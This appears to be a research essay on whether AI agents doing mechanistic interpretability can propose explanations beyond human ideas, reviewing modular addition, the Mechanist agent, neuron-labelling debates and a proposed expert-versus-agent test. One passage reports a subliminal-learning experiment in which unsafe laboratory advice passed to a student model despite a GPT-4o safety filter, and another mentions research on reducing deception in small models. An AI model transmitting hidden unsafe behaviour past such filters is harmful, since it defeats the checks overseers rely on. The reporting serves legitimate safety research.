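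Making more proposals helps less than the formula suggests because proposals from the same model are correlated. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten an agent settles early on the wrong kind of mechanism and never proposes the right one, while in the tenth each proposal has a 1% chance of being right. The average p is still 0.001, but 3,000 proposals from a single run now have only about a 10% chance of including the right one. Splitting them across 30 separate runs of 100 would raise this to about 86%. Han and colleagues found that the extra starting hypotheses for their SAE features were often redundant, which is a sign of such correlation.

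It is not obvious that p can be above zero for a truth that is missing from the training text. An earlier theory, by Kalai and Vempala, treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model under that assumption gives almost no probability to unseen truths. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes more credible than noise without settling them. If each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods from the frontier lies between

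α / (1 − α) and β / (1 − β).

For example, if the probabilities run from 1% to 20%, a model should produce somewhere between 4 and 99 falsehoods for every discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. As the theory predicts, models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. These discoveries matched results newer than the models' training data, so p was above zero for them. But a new formula with the desired properties is a familiar kind of answer, so the experiments don't show whether p is above zero for a new kind of explanation.

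False hypotheses matter because an agent has to test everything it proposes. If each proposal has a probability p = 0.001 of being correct, 3,000 proposals contain about 3 correct hypotheses and 2,997 false ones. If every correct hypothesis and 1% of the false ones pass the agent's test, about 33 hypotheses survive, and each has about a 9% chance of being right.

A second test with the same error rate would let through fewer than one false hypothesis on average, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's, and in interpretability they often are not. For example, patching more single components may never rule out a hypothesis that is wrong only about how two components interact. Someone then has to choose among the remaining hypotheses, and a person or judge who chooses the most plausible one may well discard a true but unfamiliar mechanism.

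### The argument that models reproduce human priors

The reproduction argument runs as follows:

1. A language model learns from text written by people which statements tend to follow which.
2. Its hypotheses about a network are therefore ones that people have proposed for similar evidence, or close variants of them.
3. Some networks use mechanisms unlike anything people have proposed.
4. Experiments can support or refute a hypothesis, but cannot supply one that the agent has not proposed.
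5. For these mechanisms, then, p is zero or negligible, and an agent can at best reach human ideas at lower cost.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, the invention of an explanation for something puzzling. He grants that current models find patterns in data and derive consequences from premises, and he thinks a model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein arrived at one of those assumptions, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, by imagining the physical sensations of a falling observer. Zahavy argues that a model trained on text has no such experience to draw on.

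This applies poorly to neural networks, because nobody has physical experience of a residual stream and so human researchers have no advantage of that kind. Zahavy's remedy is a simulated world in which an AI system can intervene, for example by cutting the cable of an imagined lift. An interpretability agent already has something better, since it can change any activation in the actual network and observe the result. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says the simulation would need a different form in mathematics or computer science.

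Another part of his argument does apply to interpretability. Newton's theory fitted the observations so well that astronomers explained its one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, by proposing an undiscovered planet. A system that revised its theory only after failed predictions would have had little reason to look for a new theory of gravity. Similarly, an interpretability agent that stops once its hypothesis passes the tests has no reason to look for a better one. Other hypotheses may pass the same tests, since Méloux and colleagues found many contradictory explanations that fitted a tiny network perfectly.

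The weakest step in the argument is from premise 1 to premise 2. People also learn most of their concepts from other people and still make discoveries, so learning from human text cannot by itself rule out discovery. A model can also give a reasonable probability to a sentence that nobody has written. A defender can reply that the number of possible combinations is enormous, and that a model without guidance will mostly produce familiar ones. The agents that began with "apple" and "dog", or with stereotypes about who wears an apron, support this reply, but they show only that p is low for unusual hypotheses, which is a weaker claim than premise 2.

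Premise 3 is plausible, but nobody can give a clear example, because a person has already proposed any mechanism that researchers understand well enough to describe.

### The argument that agents can go beyond them

The widening argument starts from what an agent can do with its training:

1. An agent can make thousands of proposals, so it can reach hypotheses with a small p.
2. It has read about more fields than any researcher, so it can combine ideas that few people know together.
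3. By writing hypotheses as code, it can state mechanisms that have no short description in English.
4. Each experimental result enters its prompt and can greatly raise the probability of a hypothesis that it would otherwise hardly ever have proposed.
5. An agent can therefore propose and confirm mechanisms that people would not have thought of.

Generating more hypotheses helps only if the model has some chance of proposing a correct one and the tests are strict enough to reject false ones. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects practically every invalid proof, so a system can generate thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Experiments on neural networks reject false hypotheses much less reliably, so success in mathematics does not carry over directly.

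Mathematics offers good evidence for recombination. The journalist 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), reports that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced new, small abstractions to reach its answer. He added that it built on ideas already in the literature and made no leap like Einstein's. Someone who accepts the reproduction argument might say that the parts were still human, but that standard seems too strict for judging agents, because most human discoveries would not count as new under it either.

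Writing hypotheses as code lets an agent express a wider range of them, but the agent won't necessarily propose the new ones. Even if it may write any program, it will mostly write programs like those it has read. A search procedure could avoid this by changing the code at random, but it would produce many more false candidates, and people might not understand the program that passed testing.

The fourth premise is the most important because it contradicts the idea that experiments only filter a fixed list of hypotheses. Which hypotheses an agent is likely to propose depends on the evidence in its prompt. A model asked how a network adds numbers might never mention cosines, but it probably would after seeing a graph of a wave.

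Feedback has limits too, because the agent first has to make the measurement that reveals the wave, and its choice of measurements depends on what it already expects. Revisions also tend to be small. The Zendo researchers compare their method to "normal science", which works within an existing framework, and say that the method does not conjecture unseen objects.

Data alone does not guarantee a good theory. 张 describes an experiment in which Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model arrived at a different, wrong law of gravity for each system.

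### Would an earlier agent have found the addition circle?

Modular addition is a useful test for both arguments, because researchers did not expect the mechanism they found. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means that it subtracts 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more. It works in three steps:

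1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a vector, represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). This places the number on a circle. The network does this for several frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.
2. The attention heads and the MLP add the angles, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The final layers score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the frequencies.

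For example, 50 + 90 = 140, which is 27 modulo 113. When c = 27, a + b − c is exactly 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so every cosine is 1. The network mainly uses the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five count equally, their cosines add up to a score of 5 for the answer 27 and about −2 for 26. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

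Would an agent with the abilities of a current model propose the mechanism if it had been trained only on text from before anyone announced this result? The agent would receive the trained network and could write any code.

An agent could certainly express the mechanism, because trigonometric identities and Fourier transforms are much older than neural networks. It could also test the mechanism by computing a Fourier transform and removing frequencies with a few lines of code. An agent limited to attention patterns and logit-lens readings on a handful of examples would have a much harder time, because the waves appear only across many inputs.

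Whether the mechanism would be proposable depends on what the agent measured first. Nanda and colleagues describe their first line of evidence as "surprising periodicity". If an MLP neuron's activation is plotted for all 12,769 pairs of inputs, it rises and falls in regular waves. Let q be the probability that the agent makes such a plot or an equivalent measurement, p₁ the probability that it then proposes the mechanism, and p₀ the probability that it does so without the plot. Then

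p = q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀.

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.05, p₁ is 0.2 and p₀ is zero. Then p is 0.01, and the chance that at least one of 300 independent investigations finds the mechanism is about 95%. If q rose to 0.5, about 30 investigations would give the same chance. A routine instruction to plot every component over all its inputs might raise q this much without mentioning trigonometry.

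A capable agent that could write its own code would therefore probably have found the mechanism, though perhaps not on its first attempt. This conclusion looks more certain in hindsight than it is, because anyone who knows the answer also knows which plot to make. If an agent did find the mechanism, that would refute the claim that models can only repeat published explanations, but it wouldn't show that agents can find mechanisms that people can't, because people found this one.

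A grader who expected the network to do ordinary addition and then subtract 113 could also have rejected a correct answer. Even the published mechanism is not a safe standard for judging answers about other networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that researchers named this mechanism the "clock" algorithm and found an alternative called "pizza", and that one network can represent several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can be enough to produce a different mechanism.

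Multiplication is a harder test because the researchers' choice of tool hid the mechanism. When they applied the same Fourier transform to networks that multiply modulo a prime, they saw a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mixture to the transform, which suits addition but not multiplication. With a transform designed for multiplication, only a few frequencies matter. The network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5.

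An agent trained on text from before this result would have had in its training data both the papers that used the unsuitable transform and the number theory needed to correct them. If it repeated the published analysis and reported that the mechanism was messy, that would support the reproduction argument. If it regularly switched to the right transform, that would be good evidence for recombination. Researchers could run this test with any capable model whose training data ended before the paper appeared, if they blocked its web access.

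### Removing the answer from a model

For older discoveries, some researchers train models only on historical text. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion weights and learned from English text published before 1905, so its training data contains nothing about special relativity. 张 reports that a similar model, trained on data from before 1900, mostly failed but once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. A failure by such a small model is weak evidence about a current one. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, trained on pre-1931 text, allows a fairer comparison because it has a modern counterpart with the same architecture and training compute. Later facts can also leak into historical training data. One supposed 1930 model sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s.

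*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a result from a trained model and testing whether the model can derive it again from permitted axioms and tools. This would keep most of a current model's abilities, but researchers find it hard to remove knowledge that is entangled with other knowledge, and a little further training can bring it back. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology. This makes the discoveries harder to recall, though a well-posed puzzle may already contain the insight that the original researchers lacked.

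### Observations that would count

Several results would help to decide between the arguments:

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Agents fail on planted mechanisms that no person would be likely to design, but recognise the right hypothesis when it is on a list | Reproduction, since the agents can test the hypothesis but do not propose it |
| More runs with varied prompts stop producing new hypotheses, and experts had already proposed nearly all of them | Reproduction |
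| Agents and experts find the same mechanisms at equal numbers of proposals, and the agents cost less | Merely cheaper |
| On an unpublished network, an agent's hypothesis correctly predicts new interventions, and the hypotheses of experts with the same evidence and number of proposals do not | Widening |

The last result would be stronger evidence if it happened repeatedly and if the agent had fixed its predictions in advance. With enough agents and networks, some false hypotheses will beat the experts' hypotheses by chance.

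Later research can also serve as a check. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) compared laws written by a language-model system with results from 4,554 papers published after the system's knowledge cutoff. Interpretability researchers could likewise date and store an agent's hypotheses for later comparison. If people later discovered the same mechanism, that would show that the agent had not copied it from them, but also that people could reach it and the agent had only proposed it sooner.

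No experiment can establish that p, the chance that a single proposal identifies the true mechanism, is exactly zero. If 3,000 independent proposals all miss the mechanism, p is probably below about 0.001, since a higher value would produce at least one success at least 95% of the time. Correlated proposals would give a weaker limit. The reproduction argument is therefore easier to test as a claim that p is too small to matter for a stated number of proposals.

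## Evidence on whether agents go beyond human ideas

Two projects from 2026 offer direct evidence, because their agents studied networks that nobody had fully explained. Most of the other evidence is about research ideas in general and applies only partly to interpretability.

### Mechanist

Most interpretability agents start with a component that someone has chosen. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can start with only a topic, such as "Improve the safety of LLMs from a mechanistic interpretability perspective". Before it proposes anything, Mechanist searches about 13,000 interpretability studies and a second database of 43 million papers from 26 fields, to borrow ideas from subjects such as psychology. It then runs experiments with a library of 32 standard methods, checks whether the results hold for other data or models, and revises the hypothesis or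 the experiment if they don't. In the published case studies, it ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

Mechanist's most detailed finding is about how language models separate facts from what people believe. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. A model can wrongly answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked where James thinks it is. Mechanist hypothesised that the two mistakes come from competing computations, and looked for attention heads in Pythia-1B that help answer one question but not the other.

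Zeroing some attention heads reduced accuracy on one type of question but not the other. Zeroing head 4.1 reduced accuracy on questions about James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on questions about the fact stayed at 0.71. Zeroing three other heads reduced accuracy on the fact from 0.78 to 0.21, while accuracy on James's belief rose to 1.00. Zeroing randomly chosen heads had little effect. Amplifying the heads relevant to each question also improved accuracy on new questions, by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B.

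These results show that the heads matter, but they don't establish that the heads deal with beliefs. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.21 means the model usually gave James's answer to the factual question. The three heads may stop the model from copying a place name it has just read, whether or not anyone believes it. Copying would also explain the other result, because the prompt states James's answer outright. The random-head controls don't rule this out. A better test would be a prompt that mentions Los Angeles as a misprint on a poster that nobody believes.

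The idea behind the hypothesis also came from people. A study by human researchers had already shown that language models confuse belief with knowledge, and Wang and colleagues say that research on human belief and theory of mind motivated the distinction between the two questions. Mechanist's contribution was to apply this distinction to particular heads. The result is a real hypothesis about a network and fits the recombination argument well, but it is not a new kind of explanation.

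A second finding extends a published effect called subliminal learning. Earlier researchers had shown that a model fine-tuned on number sequences from a model that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too. Mechanist trained a teacher model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, and trained a student on them. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that included images, compared with 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

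GPT-4o may have missed some careless advice. In one published example, the advice is to store used sharps "in containers", with no mention that they should be puncture-proof. A second experiment is less open to this objection because bananas are easy to spot in a picture. Mechanist trained an image generator to prefer bananas, removed every banana from its pictures, and trained a student on the rest, which were mostly apples. When asked for its favourite fruit, the student drew bananas 25.6% of the time, against 2.1% for a control. The prediction is surprising, though close to the published effect, and it doesn't explain the mechanism behind the behaviour.

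In a third case, the researchers gave Mechanist the goal of making Evo2, a model that writes DNA, produce sequences for proteins with more helices. Mechanist searched a list of sparse autoencoder features that others had already labeled, picked one for helices and amplified it. The predicted helix content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while amplifying a random feature had no such effect.

Wang and colleagues also compared Mechanist's hypotheses with those of Claude Code and another research agent, AI Scientist, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each system wrote ten hypotheses on each of four topics, and Mechanist's received the highest average scores for novelty, impact and testability. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave all the scores, and the comparison included no hypotheses written by people. Human experts graded only a separate test, in which the systems designed experiments to check claims from 16 published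 papers. Mechanist did best there too, which is good evidence that it runs experiments well, but this did not test whether people would have thought of its hypotheses.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers have long treated neurons as hard to explain because many respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata's team did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides as separate "poles". They estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

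Cammarata warns against treating the 90% figure as exact, since it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and about steam engines.

The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had used it for years as an example of a neuron that detects unrelated things. Cammarata now interprets it as a detector of sharp V shapes that open outwards. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) ("Is AI cracking AI's black box?"), foxes' faces and rising flames also activate it, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

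A person seems to have proposed this reading. DeepTech深科技 attributes it to Cammarata, who went back to the images that activate the neuron and to its connections with other neurons. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, also credits Cammarata.

The broader theory also came from people, and first appeared in a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote. Cammarata calls it recursive generalisation, meaning that a neuron starts with one job and then takes on related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither of those strings.

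The agents contributed mainly by working at a scale that people could not. They proposed descriptions of individual neurons, looked for counterexamples and ran tests. In one blind test, one agent described a neuron and another, which saw only the description, wrote new text to activate it. DeepTech深科技 also reports a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. Where the descriptions could be assessed, 76% of the new texts expected to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of similar texts expected not to. In a larger analysis, agents examined up to 100,000 attribution graphs.

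In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge who read the descriptions could tell texts that activated a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy comparison because random texts seldom resemble the description. More impressively, agents could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But like the similar test that Han and colleagues used, this one doesn't penalise overly narrow descriptions.

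The gain from these descriptions is mostly in their number. They are new hypotheses in that nobody had written them down before, but most of the published examples name familiar things, such as Donald Trump or the *Titanic*, that a person studying the same neuron would probably have named too.

The automated tools also made at least one mistake like the one about cats and cars. They reported that the *Titanic* neuron had some unrelated functions, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tools missed this because they looked only at the text before each activation, and people had to work out what was missing.

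### What the critics dispute

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic view of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay's claim.

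Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open models, shows how large that second task may be. It measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token for its loss (its prediction error) to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of one prediction could therefore be very large even if every neuron had a clear label. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure itself.

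Other evidence supports Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John. An agent that looked only at those texts could easily conclude that the neuron has two unrelated functions.

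The neuron for cats and cars would make a good test of the reproduction argument. Researchers could give the neuron and image-generation tools to an agent whose training data ended before October 2026. The published literature would lead the agent to report two unrelated functions, but an agent that generated V shapes without cats or cars might find the function they share. So far, agents have mostly exposed doubtful human interpretations without replacing them. For example, their disagreements drew attention to mislabelled heads in published circuits, but people then ran the tests.

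### An agent that kept to small steps

The remaining studies are about research ideas in general, not explanations of neural networks. They show how agents search when nobody tells them what to try next.

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours to improve an unusual image classifier, whose attention layers compared channels (kinds of visual feature) instead of positions in the image. The agent proposed one change at a time, trained the network, and kept the change only if accuracy improved.

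The agent's first change accounted for 21.4 of the 26.9 points of accuracy it eventually gained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The change added an MLP, a component ordinary transformers already have, to each attention block. Progress stalled after 13 experiments, and only six of the next 29 changes helped, by an average of 0.17 points each.

The researchers then let the agent search the literature, explicitly allowed it to change the network's code, and told it to base its ideas on published work. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.10% to 96.59%. The share of the agent's changes that helped rose only slightly, from 36% to 38%, so the new setup mainly affected the kind of idea it proposed. Because the researchers introduced all three parts of the setup at once, the study cannot show which one mattered most.

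Keeping only changes that improve the result explains much of this caution. If two changes help only when made together, the agent tries the first, sees no improvement and discards it. Interpretability agents that revise an explanation only when its score rises have the same problem.

But Safdar and Saadeldin think some of the caution came from the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, it made several safe proposals even when the rules allowed another bold one, and it kept returning to the same well-known papers. Near the end, it wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another small variation.

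The agent sometimes went against the standard view. Transformers usually work better with several attention heads in each layer, but the agent found that this network worked better with one, and gave a sensible reason. Other researchers had reported much the same for a similar design, though the agent apparently had not looked up their paper.

This was a single run, and no human researcher worked on the same problem under the same rules. A person who could make only one change at a time might well have stalled too.

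### Novel ideas that repeat

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known comparison of research ideas from people and models. Over 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing which came from a model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than those written by researchers. But when the model wrote 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

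The model's ideas lost their lead in novelty once researchers carried them out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, including on novelty. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the novelty of Mechanist's hypotheses before anyone had tested them, which is a reason to discount those scores.

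Using several models may not reduce repetition much. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". If models from different companies also repeat one another in interpretability, a thousand proposals from ten models may contain far fewer than a thousand independent attempts to find a rare mechanism.

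Giving a model varied reading seems to help. Wang and colleagues had Mechanist write 140 hypotheses on each topic and turned each one into a vector hᵢ that represents its meaning. They measured how far the hypotheses spread from their average c:

D = (‖h₁ − c‖ + ‖h₂ − c‖ + … + ‖hₙ − c‖) / n.

Without the database of studies, the spread was smaller and stopped growing sooner. The measure is flawed, because it can place two hypotheses far apart when they describe the same mechanism in the language of different fields. Even so, the result suggests that some of the repetition comes from the contents of the prompt and is therefore fairly easy to reduce.

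### Beating researchers and failing to match them

Two recent studies of AI research seem to have conflicting results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

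In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

The results are compatible. When a failure is measurable, an agent can try many ideas and keep what works, so it may beat experts without having any idea they would find strange. Epoch AI's models could also run experiments, but they had to come up with something close to one particular advance, and apparently did not. This is some evidence for the reproduction argument, but missing one method is only weak evidence about others, and most researchers would not have invented that method either.

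### New hypotheses, better selection or more volume

An agent may get better results because it proposes something new, because it chooses better among known ideas, or because it makes more attempts. The findings differ in which of these they support:

| Finding | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|
| Mechanist's heads for belief and fact | A new hypothesis about particular heads, based on a human distinction |
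| Mechanist's results on unsafe advice and bananas | A new prediction that extends a published effect |
| Mechanist's feature for protein helices | Better selection, from existing labels |
| The V-shape reading of the neuron for cats and cars | A new hypothesis, apparently from a person |
| Agents' descriptions of neurons in Qwen models | More volume |
| The architecture agent's recovery | Better selection, mostly from published designs |
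| Repetition within and between models | A limit on what more volume can achieve |
| Agents' methods against ideas from 28 researchers | Probably better selection and more volume |
| The failure to match a recent training method | No new hypothesis of the kind required |

Mechanist comes closest to showing that agents can propose something new about a network. But nobody asked experts what they would have proposed on the same topics, so a well-read researcher might have quickly reached the same hypotheses.

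### The missing experiment

A direct test would have experts write down their hypotheses before an agent studies the same network. The network should contain a mechanism that its builders planted and have not published.

1. The builders generate RASP programs by combining basic operations at random, and keep those that do a recognisable task in an unusual way. They compile each program and retrain the network so that its weights look natural, as Gupta and colleagues did for InterpBench. They then use interchange interventions to check that the network follows the planted program and not the obvious one.
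2. Ten experts receive the task, a list of components and a fixed set of first measurements. Each writes down five hypotheses, and for each hypothesis predicts the results of several interventions. The builders seal these lists.
3. The experts and the agent then run their own experiments, with the same tools and the same limit on the number of hypotheses. The agent never sees the experts' lists.
4. The builders grade every hypothesis by how well it predicts interventions that neither side has run, including some that change two components at once. This avoids relying on a judge who may prefer familiar explanations.

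The same model also does two control runs. In one, it gets no measurements, to show what it can guess. In the other, it gets a list that includes the right mechanism, to show whether it can recognise that mechanism.

If the experts have already listed the right mechanism, an agent that finds it has selected well, perhaps with fewer resources. If the experts miss it both before and after their own experiments, and the agent finds it within the same limit, the agent has proposed something they did not. If the agent finds it only after thousands more attempts, the result shows the value of making many attempts, since even a rare hypothesis will probably turn up if there are enough independent ones.

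One network would not be enough, because the agent might succeed on it by luck. Even if ten experts make five proposals each and all 50 are wrong, their chance of success could still be as high as about 6% per proposal, since 0.94⁵⁰ is about 0.05. The builders would therefore need dozens of networks, and should look at those on which only the agent or only the experts succeed. If there were nine such networks and the two sides were equally good, the agent would win eight or more only about 2% of the time (10 in 512).

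Most of the tools already exist, and an agent such as HyVE is cheap to run. The experts' time would be the main expense.

Success on planted mechanisms might still not carry over to language models, because a random program may be very different from what training produces. A second round could use a trained network that nobody has studied. Nobody would know the correct answer, so the builders would have to compare the two sides by their sealed predictions alone.
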